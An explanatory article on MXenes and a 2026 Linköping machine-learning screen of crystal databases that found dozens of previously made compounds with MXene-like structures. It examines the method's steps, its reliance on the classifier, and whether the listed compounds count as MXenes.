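# Linköping's 33 overlooked MXenes and the use of AI to search old scientific records

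## What is an MXene?

MXenes are a family of layered materials whose sheets are only a few atoms thick. On 29 October 2026, a team led from Linköping University in Sweden reported in *Science* that a machine-learning search of crystal databases had found 33 compounds that chemists had already made but the field had never recognised as MXenes. The list then inspired the team to make 11 new MXenes, according to Linköping University's *Hidden and forgotten 2D materials are discovered with AI* (2026). The August preprint of the same work, *Data-driven discovery and rapid, direct synthesis of MXenes* (Saffar Shamshirgar, Portugal and colleagues, 2026), listed 38 such compounds, 36 of which date from before 2011, the year of the first MXene.

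In 2011, "MXene" (pronounced roughly "max-een") meant the material left after acid had dissolved one kind of atom out of a particular type of ceramic. Chemists now use the name for sheets with the same structure, however they make them. A compound can be older than the family it belongs to partly because of this change in meaning, and partly because nobody in the field had read some of the old papers.

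### From MAX phase to MXene

Graphite is a layered crystal. Strong chemical bonds hold the carbon atoms together within each layer, but only the van der Waals force, a weak attraction between atoms that share no bond, holds the layers to each other. The layers therefore separate easily. In 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov used sticky tape to isolate single layers of graphite, known as graphene. Other crystals with weakly attached layers, such as molybdenum disulfide, separate almost as easily. Physicists call the resulting sheets two-dimensional materials because they are only one or a few atoms thick.

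MXenes are made from layered ceramics called MAX phases. M is a transition metal such as titanium, A is most often aluminium or silicon, and X is carbon or nitrogen. Slabs of M and X alternate with single planes of A atoms. Chemists have known these compounds since the 1960s as soft ceramics that conduct electricity. According to Physics Today's *A family of two-dimensional conductors comes into bloom* (2023), the bonds between the A atoms and their neighbours are weaker than those between M and X, but still much stronger than van der Waals forces. A lump of MAX phase therefore tends to crack along the A planes, but tape cannot lift a single slab out of it. In Argonne National Laboratory's *From atomic chaos to custom materials*, Brian Wyatt, a researcher at a US government laboratory, compares a MAX phase to a textbook with all its pages glued shut, where the glue has to be dissolved to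 get one page out.

The first MXene came from Ti₃AlC₂, a MAX phase whose atomic planes repeat in the order titanium, carbon, titanium, carbon, titanium, aluminium. In the early 2000s, Yury Gogotsi's group at Drexel University in Philadelphia had shown that it could strip both the M and the A atoms out of a carbide MAX phase, leaving porous carbon. In *Two‐Dimensional Nanocrystals Produced by Exfoliation of Ti3AlC2*, Naguib, Kurtoglu and colleagues (2011) report putting Ti₃AlC₂ powder into hydrofluoric acid at room temperature. The acid removed only the aluminium, because the titanium–carbon bonds were stronger. This left Ti₃C₂ as thin sheets, stacks of sheets, and sheets that had rolled up into cones.

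Chemists call this selective dissolving etching, and for years they knew little about how it proceeds inside a grain of powder. Anayee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-by-layer mechanism of the MAX phase to MXene transformation*, followed it under an optical microscope and by collecting the gas it released. Etching starts at once on the two flat faces of a particle and moves inward one layer at a time. In the vanadium compound V₂AlC, its speed depends on how fast substances diffuse to and from the reaction front. In Ti₃AlC₂, it depends mainly on the reaction at the front itself, and a further reaction at the particle's surface accounts for more than a quarter of the total time. The outer sheets come free first and so stay in the acid longest, which makes the acid more likely to remove atoms that should remain. The resulting defects later let air and water attack the material.

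In a follow-up paper, Naguib and colleagues treated five more MAX phases the same way. They left the powders in acid for 10 to 72 hours and then separated the layers with ultrasound. The five included a tantalum carbide, two compounds with mixed metals and one with both carbon and nitrogen, so the method was clearly not limited to titanium carbide. The group also explained that they dropped the A from MAX because the A atoms had been removed, and took the ending from graphene because the sheets resembled it.

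### The formula and the surface

Later MXenes differ from Ti₃C₂ in thickness and composition. *The world of two-dimensional carbides and nitrides (MXenes)*, a 2021 review by VahidMohammadi, Rosen and Gogotsi, gives their general formula as Mₙ₊₁XₙTₓ, where n runs from 1 to 4. (Johanna Rosen leads the Linköping group.) A sheet always has one more layer of metal than of carbon or nitrogen, so metal lies on both of its outer faces. Ti₂C (n = 1) has three layers of atoms, Ti₃C₂ (n = 2) has five, and the thickest MXenes (n = 4) have nine. M can also stand for two or more metals, mixed at random or arranged in a regular order.

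Adding or removing a single layer changes how an MXene behaves. A dilute solution of Ti₂C looks red because the sheets absorb light at a wavelength of about 550 nanometres (Gogotsi, 2023, *The Future of MXenes*). With one more layer each of titanium and carbon, the absorption moves to 780 nanometres, at the edge of the infrared, and the solution looks green.

The T in the formula stands for the terminations, the atoms that bond to the outer metal layers. A bare metal surface seldom stays bare, so when aluminium leaves Ti₃AlC₂, the titanium atoms that were bonded to it bond instead to atoms from the surrounding liquid. In hydrofluoric acid, the terminations are an uncontrolled mixture of fluorine, oxygen and hydroxyl (an oxygen with a hydrogen attached), and the subscript x indicates that the exact proportions vary. Anasori, a materials scientist at Purdue University, puts the usual total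 at about two terminations per formula unit, or one on each face. "Ti₃C₂" is therefore shorthand for Ti₃C₂Tₓ, the material that the acid produced in 2011.

When a single element fills every surface site, chemists write its symbol in the formula. Ti₂CO₂ is titanium carbide covered with oxygen, and Ti₂CCl₂ is the same sheet covered with chlorine. The general formula for the thinnest of these sheets is M₂XT₂, with two metal atoms, one light atom between them and two surface atoms. The Linköping team searched for this formula.

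The terminations are part of the material, and changing them can change its properties. VahidMohammadi and colleagues give the example of niobium carbide (Nb₂C), which becomes a superconductor when it has sulfur, selenium or NH groups on its surface, meaning that it carries current without resistance below a certain temperature. The same carbide showed no such change with oxygen on its surface or with no terminations.

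### Stacks and single sheets

After etching, the sheets remain stacked, but more loosely, like the folds of an accordion. This stacked form is called a multilayer MXene. It looks like a powder, and it is two-dimensional only in the sense that it is made of two-dimensional sheets.

Separating the stack into single sheets or very thin flakes takes a further step, called delamination. Chemists usually insert ions or molecules into the gaps to move the sheets further apart, then shake the material in a liquid until flakes come loose. The inserted ions or molecules can affect how well the material conducts afterwards. Tetrabutylammonium, a bulky organic ion often used for this purpose, keeps the flakes far apart even in a dried film, which makes it harder for electrons to hop between them. Small ions, such as those of the alkali metals, leave narrow gaps, so the film conducts better. The separated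 flakes can also be restacked into a more useful shape, such as a film. Linköping University notes that a film a few millimetres thick may contain several million layers.

VahidMohammadi and colleagues count both multilayer and delaminated forms as MXenes, distinguishing them only by the prefixes "ml" and "d". The Linköping case depends on this convention because crystal databases describe bulk solids. If the name applied only to separated flakes, no entry in those databases could be an MXene.

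### Why chemists wanted more of them, and how many there are

A sheet a few atoms thick has a very large surface area for its weight, and most of its atoms are on or near the surface. This is useful in applications that rely on processes that happen at a surface, such as batteries and catalysts. Graphene has the same advantage, so surface area alone doesn't explain the interest in MXenes.

Conduction is the rarer property. An ordinary metal such as gold stops conducting when it is only atoms thick, because its structure deforms. Graphene is on the border between metal and semiconductor, and its conductivity falls by many orders of magnitude once oxygen or hydroxyl groups attach to it. Ti₃C₂ conducts like a metal even with those groups on its surface. The groups also let it disperse in water, so manufacturers can paint or print with it. Gogotsi describes MXenes as "metallic clays" and gives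 a conductivity of more than 20,000 siemens per centimetre for films of Ti₃C₂. That is about a thirtieth of copper's conductivity, which is remarkable for a material applied as an ink.

Chemists can also change the surface after making the sheet. Heating Ti₃C₂Br₂ to 300 °C with lithium hydride removes the bromine and leaves bare Ti₃C₂, and other reactions replace the bromine with sulfur, selenium or tellurium. The terminations shift the energies of the conducting electrons, so changing them adjusts a sheet's electrical behaviour without rebuilding it. Theory predicts that every MXene would be a metal with a bare surface, but some become semiconductors with terminations.

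MXenes were slow to attract attention. Gogotsi told Physics Today that the discovery "came at the wrong time." Geim and Novoselov had just won the Nobel Prize for graphene, and few physicists wanted to switch from peeling graphite with sticky tape to etching with an acid that dissolves glass. VahidMohammadi and colleagues date the "gold rush" in MXene research to 2017.

The number of known MXenes depends on what counts as a separate one. In 2021 VahidMohammadi and colleagues counted more than 30 that chemists had made and more than 100 that theory predicted. They ignored surface terminations, so Ti₂C was one MXene whether it carried oxygen or chlorine, and they treated random mixtures of metals as additional to these totals. In November 2023 Gogotsi put the number at more than 50, or probably close to 100 with the mixtures and different surfaces included. Drexel University's *Understanding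 Orderly and Disorderly Behavior in 2D Nanomaterials Could Enable Bespoke Design* still gave the number as "more than 50" in September 2025.

That last announcement shows how loosely MXenes are counted. Drexel University credits the researchers with 40 MXenes, 30 of them new, while Argonne National Laboratory says the 40 compounds in the same study are MAX phases, the parent materials. The additions from Linköping need similar care. In the preprint, Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues say they add 49 members to the family, the 38 they found and the 11 they made, but they count every termination separately. The 11 they made contain only seven different metals, each with carbon, and would count as seven under the 2021 rule. It would therefore be wrong to compare 49 with "more than 50" and conclude that the family has nearly doubled.

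### How the word widened

For most of the first decade of MXene research, "MXene" meant much the same in practice as "etched MAX phase". In 2021, VahidMohammadi and colleagues still described MXenes as the product of a top-down method, typically the removal of A atoms from a MAX phase. Argonne's account also begins with this method.

The surface changed first. In 2019 chemists began to etch MAX phases in molten metal chlorides instead of water-based acid, which produced sheets terminated only with chlorine. The next year V. Kamysbayev, Dmitri Talapin and colleagues reported that they could exchange such halogens (the group of elements that includes fluorine, chlorine and bromine) for other atoms, or remove them altogether. These sheets still began as MAX phases, so nobody had reason to dispute calling them MXenes. The change also made it possible to give a sheet an exact formula, which a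 random mixture of surface atoms had prevented. Ti₂CCl₂, for example, is a definite compound with a repeating structure that one can look up and compare with other compounds.

The definition then stopped depending on how the material was made. In 2023 Talapin's group at the University of Chicago made Ti₂CCl₂ directly from titanium, graphite and titanium tetrachloride, with no MAX phase at any stage. Chemists already called Ti₂CCl₂ made by etching an MXene, so they used the same name for the identical sheets made directly. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues write that direct synthesis "broadened the concept of MXenes beyond MAX-derived structures".

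Researchers used the term "MXene" more cautiously a few years earlier. When D. L. Druffel and colleagues described the yttrium compound Y₂CF₂ in 2019, their paper's title referred to "MXene-like sheets". Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues now list it among the discovered MXenes.

The choice of metals has widened too. In July 2026 a team led from the Ningbo Institute of Materials Technology and Engineering in China published MXenes whose metal is a lanthanide, one of the elements from lanthanum to lutetium. Xia and Huang (2026), in *Lanthanide MXene, a new two-dimensional material, synthesised for the first time* (the original is in Chinese), describe how the team first made a layered compound of the metal with a halogen, then heated it with graphite so that carbon atoms slid between the paired metal planes. The sheets are semiconductors and also ferromagnetic (magnetic in the way iron is).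 Almost all earlier MXenes were metallic conductors, so metallic conductivity, the property that had made the family attractive, is evidently not required of an MXene. Whether this was the first synthesis also depends on how MXene is defined, because chemists reported a lanthanide compound of this type, Gd₂CBr₂, in 1985, according to Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues.

The Linköping preprint by Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues defines a multilayer MXene more broadly still, as a layered compound of three elements, built from M₂X slabs with a third element, T, at the termination sites. M may be a transition metal, a lanthanide or an actinide (the row of the periodic table that contains thorium and uranium). X may be carbon, nitrogen or "related light elements", which in their search included oxygen, sulfur, phosphorus and boron. The definition doesn't mention acid or a MAX phase. A chlorine-covered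 zirconium carbide from 1986 can therefore count as a MXene, though it could not have under the 2011 usage because nobody had made it by etching. Some chemists may not accept such a broad use of the word, particularly for compounds that contain neither carbon nor nitrogen. The definition also requires that delamination *would* yield M₂XT₂ sheets. This is a condition on the crystal's structure, so a compound can qualify even if nobody has managed to pull its sheets apart.

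## How did the search find them, and how much of it was AI?

Researchers have recorded where the atoms are in well over a hundred thousand inorganic crystals, so a computer can check which of those crystals meet a definition that depends only on structure. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues took such records from two databases, kept those with a suitable composition, and used a machine-learning program to pick out the ones built like MXenes. They then checked the literature to see which of these compounds chemists had made. The program was used only to analyse crystal structures, not to search papers.

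### The databases and their files

The Materials Project, based at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, and the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD), based at Northwestern University in Illinois, are free online collections of calculated properties. Their builders take crystal structures published by experimenters and recalculate each one with density functional theory, a standard way of working out a solid's energy and electronic behaviour from quantum mechanics. They also calculate compounds that nobody has made, often by taking a known crystal and swapping one element for another. An entry therefore doesn't show that a compound exists unless somebody has added the experimental tag.

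A compound from an old paper usually reaches these databases through a crystallographic collection. Chemists publish the structure, the collection's curators copy it, and the Materials Project or the OQMD imports it from there. The imported entry contains little more than a formula, a reference and a set of coordinates. The paper's language and the chemists' name for the compound don't affect a search by structure.

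The coordinates come in a Crystallographic Information File, or CIF, a plain text file with a standard layout. A crystal is one small box of atoms, the unit cell, repeated in every direction, so the file only has to describe that box. It lists the lengths of the edges, the angles between them, the positions of the atoms, and the space group, which is one of 230 possible combinations of symmetries. For Tm₂CF₂, a thulium compound that the team later made, the box is 3.61 ångströms wide and 6.25 tall (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre). It holds five atoms, but the file needs only three positions, one for each element, because the symmetry fixes the other two. Nothing in the file marks the crystal as layered, so a program has to work out from the numbers what a person would see at once in a drawing.

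### From 541 structures to 50

The table below lists the steps in the preprint's procedure. Its last column traces one compound, Gd₂CF₂, through them. H. Mattausch and colleagues reported this compound in 1991 under a German title meaning "the first gadolinium carbide fluoride".

| Step | What decided it | Structures left | Gd₂CF₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Element lists and a 2:1:2 ratio, chosen by the team | 541 | Passes, since all three elements are on the lists |
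| Structure | Random Forest score above 0.8 | 270 | Passes with 0.874 |
| Experimental tag | Label in the database | 33 | Almost certainly passes |
| Literature search | Reading by the team | 50 (17 added) | Probably needs no rescue |
| Sorting | Whether MXene researchers already knew the compound | 8 + 4 + 38 | Joins the 38 in the Treasure Chest |

For the composition step, the team drew up three lists of elements close to those in known MXenes. The M list has transition metals, rare earths and a few others, such as bismuth and uranium. The X list has six light elements, and the T list has nine common terminations. The lists allow nearly 1,700 M₂XT₂ formulae. The team searched both databases for compounds that combined one element from each list in the ratio 2:1:2, in whatever order, and merged the results into 541 candidates.

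These rules limited what the search could find. They excluded sheets with two metals or a mixture of terminations, and also Ti₃C₂, the first MXene, because with its terminations the ratio is 3:2:2. The X list mattered most. Only 11 of the 38 Treasure Chest compounds in the preprint have carbon or nitrogen as X, the elements that MXene chemists had worked with until then. The other 27 qualified because the team also allowed oxygen, sulfur and phosphorus. (It allowed boron too, but no compound with boron as X made the final list.) Oxygen, sulfur and nitrogen are on both the X list and the T list, so a compound that chemists usually write as Ce₂O₂S could enter as Ce₂SO₂, with sulfur in the middle of the sheet and oxygen on its surface.

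Many compounds have the right ratio but the wrong structure. To filter them out, the team wrote software that converts each CIF into a row of numbers, called descriptors. Some record the crystal's overall symmetry. Others summarise the distances between pairs of atoms, the density, and how much the structure varies from place to place. None of the descriptors named in the preprint directly measures whether a gap separates one sheet from the next, so the program could detect layers only through their effect on the other numbers.

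The team then trained classifiers on 525 structures known to be multilayer MXenes and 525 known not to be. Since 525 is several times the number of MXenes that have been made, most of the positive examples were presumably calculated structures. The team deliberately varied the negative examples.

The team trained four kinds of classifier this way. A support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates two groups of points. A multilayer perceptron is a small neural network. A simplified graph-based model represents a crystal as a network of atoms linked to their neighbours. The team adopted the fourth, a Random Forest.

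A Random Forest consists of many decision trees, and each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the descriptors. Suppose a forest has only five trees. The first might start with whether the crystal has threefold symmetry, then move to whether its density is below a certain value. The second might start with a question about the shortest distance between two atoms. Each path through a tree ends in "MXene" or "not MXene". If four of the five trees classify a crystal as "MXene", its score is 0.8.

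The software chooses the questions during training. For each tree, it draws a random selection of the examples. At each branching point, it draws a random selection of the descriptors and picks the question that best separates the MXenes from the rest. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its own examples. Because each tree is trained on a different selection, the trees make different mistakes, and many of these cancel out in the vote.

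All 50 scores in the preprint's final list are multiples of 0.002, as they would be if a forest of 500 trees had voted on each compound. If the forest did have 500 trees, Gd₂CF₂ got 437 votes. Two lanthanum compounds, La₂PBr₂ and La₂PI₂, score exactly 0.800, or 400 votes, although the preprint gives the condition as *above* 0.8. They are on the list either because of a rounding error or because the real rule was "0.8 or more".

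Gd₂CF₂ scored lower than its close relatives Gd₂CCl₂ (0.966) and Gd₂CBr₂ (0.974). The holmium and yttrium fluorides also scored low, at 0.848 and 0.860. The fluorides probably score lower because fluorine atoms are small, so the sheets lie closer together. In the holmium compounds, the gap between sheets is 1.44 ångströms with fluorine on the surface and 3.22 with bromine, which would change both the density and the distances between atoms.

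### How far to trust the scores

According to the preprint's main text, the Random Forest performed best overall, but the error rates appear only in the supplement. These rates matter because half of the training structures were MXenes, while the share among the 541 candidates could have been quite different. For example, a hypothetical classifier that catches 95% of MXenes and wrongly passes 5% of everything else would be right about 95% of what it passes on a balanced set. If only one in ten of the 541 candidates were MXenes, it would pass about 51 true ones and 24 false ones, so about a third of its output would be wrong. A score of 0.874 is a share of votes and does not mean that the compound has an 87% chance of being an MXene.

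The main text also does not state whether any training structures were among the candidates. In a standard Random Forest, each tree trains on a random sample containing about 63% of the examples and classifies nearly all of those correctly. If a candidate had been labelled an MXene in the training data, the trees that trained on it would therefore give it about 63% of all votes. It would need less than half of the remaining votes to pass 0.8.

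This probably affects the known MXenes. The 525 examples of multilayer MXenes probably include Ti₂CCl₂, so its score of 0.990 is weak evidence that the classifier can recognise something new. The effect on the Treasure Chest depends on how the team chose its positive examples, which the main text doesn't explain. If the team took them from papers about MXenes, they would include few of the overlooked compounds. If it took every structure of the right type from a database, some of the 38 could have been training examples.

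### Tags, and what they missed

Of the 270 structures that passed the classifier, 33 had an experimental tag. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues knew that tags often lag behind the literature, so they also searched for reports of the untagged compounds. They found evidence that chemists had made 17 of them, although the preprint names only 16.

Those 16 include all eight of the compounds that chemists had described as MXenes from the start, such as Ti₂CCl₂, so the tags alone would have discarded all eight. Another two, Ta₂CSe₂ and Zr₂CCl₂, date from before 2011 and had since been reclassified as MXenes. The remaining six are in the Treasure Chest: Gd₂CBr₂, Y₂CCl₂, Y₂CBr₂, Zr₂CBr₂, Zr₂NCl₂ and Hf₂PTe₂. Reading therefore supplied at least six of the preprint's 38 overlooked compounds, and the tags supplied the other 31 or 32, depending on whether the unnamed seventeenth compound is one of the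 38. Gd₂CF₂ almost certainly had a tag, because it is one of the 34 compounds on the final list that aren't among the 16 named, and 33 of those 34 had one.

The preprint calls the literature searches "targeted" but doesn't list what the team looked up, so it's hard to judge how thorough they were. The remaining 220 high-scoring structures have no known synthesis. Most are probably hypothetical, but a few could also be forgotten compounds. The team didn't search the literature for structures that scored below 0.8, so it would have missed any forgotten MXenes among them.

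The last step was to sort the 50 by their history. Eight were MXenes that chemists had first made after 2011. Four were older compounds that MXene researchers had already rediscovered, such as niobium carbosulfide (Nb₂CS₂), first made in 1992 and again in 2020. The other 38 became the Treasure Chest. A compound counted as "overlooked" if nobody in the field had written about it as an MXene, which neither a CIF nor a Random Forest score can show.

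### How much of the work did the classifier do?

Linköping University says the researchers "used AI and supercomputers" to find the materials. Only one step of the screening used AI, a Random Forest that narrowed 541 structures to 270. Random Forests date from 2001, and training one on 1,050 examples takes seconds on an ordinary laptop. The supercomputers were presumably used for the quantum-mechanical calculations of stability, magnetism and electronic structure that make up much of the rest of the paper.

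In the 2025 interview *Discovering MXenes, the building blocks for future technology*, Gogotsi said that AI had so far brought "a lot of hype and very little useful information" to materials discovery, though it already helped researchers mine the literature. He was speaking generally, a year before the Linköping paper came out. That paper is closer to the use he approved of, but the team searched the databases by machine and the literature by hand.

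The classifier may not have been needed to find the tagged compounds. The score and the tag are separate tests, so the team could have applied them in either order. About one in eight of the structures that passed the classifier had a tag. If tags were equally common among those that failed, checking the tags first would have left around 66 structures, few enough for a crystallographer to look at one by one. Even several times that many would have taken only a few days. The classifier saved more effort on the untagged compounds, where it cut the number of formulae to look up in the literature from perhaps 475 to 237.

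Searching by structure type is a simpler method that needs no training. Crystallographers assign two compounds to the same type if their atoms occupy the same arrangement of sites, even if the elements differ. Some of the chemists who made the Treasure Chest compounds had already classified them this way. The title of the 1994 paper on Gd₂CCl₂ describes its structure as "1T type", and a 1995 title on the yttrium carbide bromides names the types 1T and 3R. (The number counts the sheets before the stacking repeats, and the letter stands for the symmetry, trigonal or rhombohedral.) Anyone could have searched the databases for 2:1:2 compounds of these types.

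Such a lookup would probably have found most of the same compounds. The MXenes in the training set fall mainly into three space groups, P6₃/mmc, P-3m1 and R-3m, while the other structures cover a much wider range. A classifier trained on this data can distinguish many MXenes by symmetry alone, and if it does, it works in roughly the same way as the lookup.

In at least one case, a lookup by structure type looks more reliable than the Random Forest. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made Y₂CCl₂ and Sc₂CCl₂ by the same route and reported the same space group, P-3m1, for both in *Semiconductive and Ferromagnetic Lanthanide MXenes Derived from Carbon Intercalated Two-dimensional Halides*. The lookup would treat them alike. The Random Forest gave the yttrium compound 0.958 and the scandium compound 0.802, and Sc₂CCl₂ would have dropped off the list if two more of the 500 trees had voted against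 it.

One reason to use a classifier is that MXene sheets can stack in more than one way. Fang and colleagues found that a single sheet of Er₂CCl₂ has the same arrangement of atoms as a sheet etched from a MAX phase, but that the sheets stack differently. A search for only the structure type of etched MXenes would miss Er₂CCl₂ and everything else that stacks the same way. A lookup works only if the person running it has thought of every relevant type beforehand. A classifier can learn several types from examples, and it can tolerate a small distortion that changes a crystal's official symmetry and makes a strict match fail.

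The team also used the scores to choose what to synthesize, which would have been harder with a lookup. It tallied which elements, in which positions, consistently scored as MXenes across the screened structures, including compounds that nobody had made. Rare-earth carbides with halogens on the surface came out as the most promising group, and the team chose its synthesis targets from it. A chemist reading the list of old compounds might have had the same idea, since Gd₂CF₂, Ho₂CF₂ and Lu₂CCl₂ are all on it, but the tally gave a reason to prefer this group over the others.

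Nobody has reported running the two methods side by side. The preprint compares four machine-learning models with each other, but its main text doesn't compare them with a simpler rule. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues write that their approach can be extended to other families of materials, and the classifier would be more useful in a family whose structure types nobody has worked out. It looks like a convenience for M₂XT₂ compounds, most of which fall into a handful of types. The decisive choices were to allow metals and light elements that MXene chemists had not been using, and to search old records.

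### 38 compounds or 33?

The preprint dates from August 2026 and has 12 authors, from Linköping University and Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. The *Science* paper has the same title and adds two authors, Topias Jussila and Maarit Karppinen, and Linköping University mentions colleagues in Finland as well as Estonia. The university gives the same number of new MXenes as the preprint, but 33 overlooked ones instead of 38. The reason for the change is not known.

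The published 33 are a different set from the 33 tagged structures in the middle of the preprint's procedure. The tagged structures include at least one of Nb₂CS₂ and Ta₂CS₂, which the team classed as already rediscovered. They also leave out the six Treasure Chest compounds that turned up only through reading.

Another group's work may help explain the drop from 38 compounds to 33. In their 2024 preprint, Fang and colleagues, the Ningbo team behind the lanthanide MXenes, reported making Y₂CCl₂, Sc₂CCl₂, Gd₂CCl₂ and Lu₂CCl₂ and called them MXenes. Their general formula also covers Gd₂CBr₂. All five are among the 38 compounds in the Treasure Chest, and removing them leaves 33. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues included them even though they cite the Ningbo preprint for a sixth compound, Er₂CCl₂. So at least four of the 38 were not strictly "unrecognised" by the time the Linköping preprint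 appeared. A reviewer at *Science* could well have pointed out the Ningbo work, which was published in *Nature* on 22 July 2026, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Sublayer Chemistry Enables Semiconducting and Magnetic Lanthanide MXenes* (2026).

A higher score threshold would explain the drop from 38 compounds to 33 equally well. The five lowest scores in the Treasure Chest belong to La₂PBr₂, La₂PI₂, Sc₂CCl₂, Hf₂PTe₂ and Zr₂PTe₂, and the next score up is 0.848. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.83 would have removed exactly those five. Neither the team nor the university has given either explanation, and the published list might even include compounds that the preprint lacked. Counts by element, decade or type of compound therefore apply to the preprint's 38 and may not hold for the 33 in *Science*.

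## Which compounds were found, and are they really MXenes?

The 38 compounds in the August preprint fall into six chemical groups. Only one group, 11 carbides and nitrides with halogen atoms on their surfaces, has a composition familiar to MXene chemists. The largest group consists of 16 rare-earth oxysulfides (compounds of a metal with oxygen and sulfur), and manufacturers already use at least two of them, in X-ray screens and colour displays. All 38 compounds have roughly the right order of atomic planes for a MXene, but in most of them strong bonds probably join what should be separate sheets.

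### The 38 by type

| Type | Number | Compounds, with the year of first report in the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth oxysulfides, M₂O₂S | 16 | M = La, Ce (1949); Pr, Nd, Sm, Eu, Gd, Tb, Dy, Ho, Er, Tm, Yb, Lu (1958); Y (1969); Sc (1978) |
| Carbide and nitride halides | 11 | Gd₂CBr₂ (1985); Sc₂CCl₂, Y₂CCl₂, Zr₂CBr₂, Sc₂NCl₂, Zr₂NCl₂ (1986); Lu₂CCl₂ (1987); Gd₂CF₂ (1991); Ho₂CF₂ (1992); Gd₂CCl₂ (1994); Y₂CBr₂ (1995) |
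| Thorium and uranium compounds | 4 | Th₂ON₂ (1966); Th₂SN₂, U₂SN₂, U₂PN₂ (1969) |
| Phosphide halides | 3 | La₂PBr₂, La₂PI₂, Y₂PBr₂ (2007) |
| Phosphide tellurides | 2 | Zr₂PTe₂ (2009); Hf₂PTe₂ (2016) |
| Sulfide nitrides | 2 | Zr₂SN₂ (2003); Hf₂SN₂ (2013) |

The 2003 date for Zr₂SN₂ is hard to check because the preprint cites a 1969 paper on yttrium oxysulfide, evidently through a numbering error. The oxysulfides are older than the table suggests. Larquet and Carenco (2020), in *Metal Oxysulfides*, trace the first one to 1827, when the chemist Mosander treated cerium oxide with hydrogen sulfide and noticed a product that contained both oxygen and sulfur. Another group later made what was probably the first pure lanthanide oxysulfide, a pale pink erbium compound, without knowing what it was. The 1949 date is when W. H. Zachariasen worked out where the atoms were, and a search by structure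 can't find anything earlier. By 1958 chemists had made the oxysulfide of every lanthanide except promethium, which is radioactive.

Zachariasen's paper also covered plutonium oxysulfide, Pu₂O₂S, which according to Larquet and Carenco has the same structure as the lanthanide compounds. The Linköping team had plutonium on its list of metals, but Pu₂O₂S is not among the 38 compounds, and the preprint's main text doesn't explain why. Chemists have also made the neptunium, americium, curium, berkelium and californium versions, but the search left those metals out. The number 38 therefore depends on where the team looked, and more compounds of this kind exist.

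In their 2021 review, VahidMohammadi and colleagues defined M as an early transition metal (one from the left side of the transition-metal block) and X as carbon, nitrogen or both. Six of the 38 fit that definition: Sc₂CCl₂, Y₂CCl₂, Y₂CBr₂, Zr₂CBr₂, Sc₂NCl₂ and Zr₂NCl₂. Another five are the same sort of compound but with a lanthanide as the metal. The Ningbo team has since published such lanthanide compounds as MXenes in *Nature*, so a chemist who follows current usage could accept all 11 by composition. The other 27 have sulfur (20 compounds), phosphorus (six) or oxygen (one) in the middle of the sheet.

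The oxysulfides also account for much of the list's variety. The Treasure Chest contains 20 metals, and Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues point out that 16 of them had not appeared in any MXene made experimentally. Ten of those 16 are on the list only in oxysulfides. If the oxysulfides turned out not to be MXenes, the list would add only six new metals.

### Were they forgotten?

Linköping University headed its announcement "Hidden and forgotten 2D materials are discovered with AI". For the largest group, "forgotten" is simply wrong.

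A phosphor is a material that absorbs radiation and gives off visible light. Gadolinium oxysulfide with a little terbium added glows bright green under X-rays, ultraviolet light or a beam of electrons. *The pH Value Control of Morphology and Luminescence Properties of Gd2O2S:Tb3+ Phosphors* describes it as widely used in X-ray imaging and puts its conversion efficiency at 12 to 25%. In many detectors, a phosphor screen turns the X-rays into light, which an ordinary light sensor records. Lutetium oxysulfide is a candidate for the same use because its dense, heavy atoms absorb X-rays well, according to *XEOL and Persistent Luminescence in Eu- and Ti-Doped Lu2O2S Materials*.

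Yttrium oxysulfide was successful as a phosphor in colour screens. With europium added, it gives off bright red light when electrons strike it, as they do in a cathode-ray television tube. *Energy Landscape and Electronic Properties of Yttrium Oxysulfide (Y2O2S)* calls it an important and widely used display material. The earliest report that Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues cite for the compound, a 1969 paper, is already about the light from Y₂O₂S containing europium.

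Physicists have also studied the two phosphide tellurides for the past decade, because some of their electrons behave as if they had very little mass. In *Uncovering the behavior of Hf2Te2P and the candidate Dirac metal Zr2Te2P* (2016), Chen, Das and colleagues grew crystals of both over three weeks and measured how they responded to strong magnetic fields. In the zirconium compound, one group of electrons had an effective mass of 0.046 times that of a free electron. The preprint cites the 2016 paper as the first report of the hafnium compound, Hf₂PTe₂, five years after the first MXene. *Distinct multiple fermionic states in a single topological metal* (2017) mapped the energies of the hafnium compound's electrons and compared its structure with that of bismuth telluride, a well-known layered crystal.

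The carbide and nitride halides can more fairly be called overlooked, though some researchers knew about them. Five of the 11 come from a 1986 paper by S.-J. Hwu, J. D. Corbett and colleagues. In the University of Chicago's *Research unveils new way to make futuristic 2D materials*, Dmitri Talapin, whose group makes MXenes directly from simple ingredients, credits Corbett's work and presents his own research as an adaptation of it four decades later. In 2019, Druffel, Lanetti and colleagues made Y₂CF₂. Their paper, *Synthesis and Electronic Structure of a 3D Crystalline Stack of MXene-Like Sheets*, observed that its crystal structure resembled that of an MXene, noted that Gd₂CF₂ and Ho₂CF₂ had the same structure, and compared it in detail with Y₂CCl₂. The three older compounds, Gd₂CF₂, Ho₂CF₂ and Y₂CCl₂, are all in the Treasure Chest.

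"Forgotten" perhaps better describes the phosphide halides, the sulfide nitrides, and the thorium and uranium compounds, but these are only nine of the 38. The preprint's wording is mostly more careful than the headline. It says that nobody had recognised or investigated the listed compounds *as MXenes*, which is true of most of them.

### Where does one sheet end?

The same sequence of atomic planes in a crystal can be grouped into layers in more than one way. In gadolinium oxysulfide, the planes repeat in the order sulfur, gadolinium, oxygen, oxygen, gadolinium. Someone looking for MXenes can start at the second oxygen plane and find a five-plane sheet, O–Gd–S–Gd–O. Larquet and Carenco instead describe slabs of gadolinium and oxygen, Gd–O–O–Gd, alternating with single planes of sulfur. Each slab contains the two neighbouring oxygen planes that the MXene description places on either side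 of a gap between sheets.

Both descriptions fit the positions of the atoms, so the choice between them depends on the bonds. Each metal atom in a lanthanide oxysulfide bonds to four oxygen atoms and three sulfur atoms. In the MXene description, the three sulfur atoms and three of the oxygen atoms belong to the same sheet as the metal atom, but the fourth oxygen belongs to the neighboring sheet, so every metal atom has a bond across the supposed gap between sheets.

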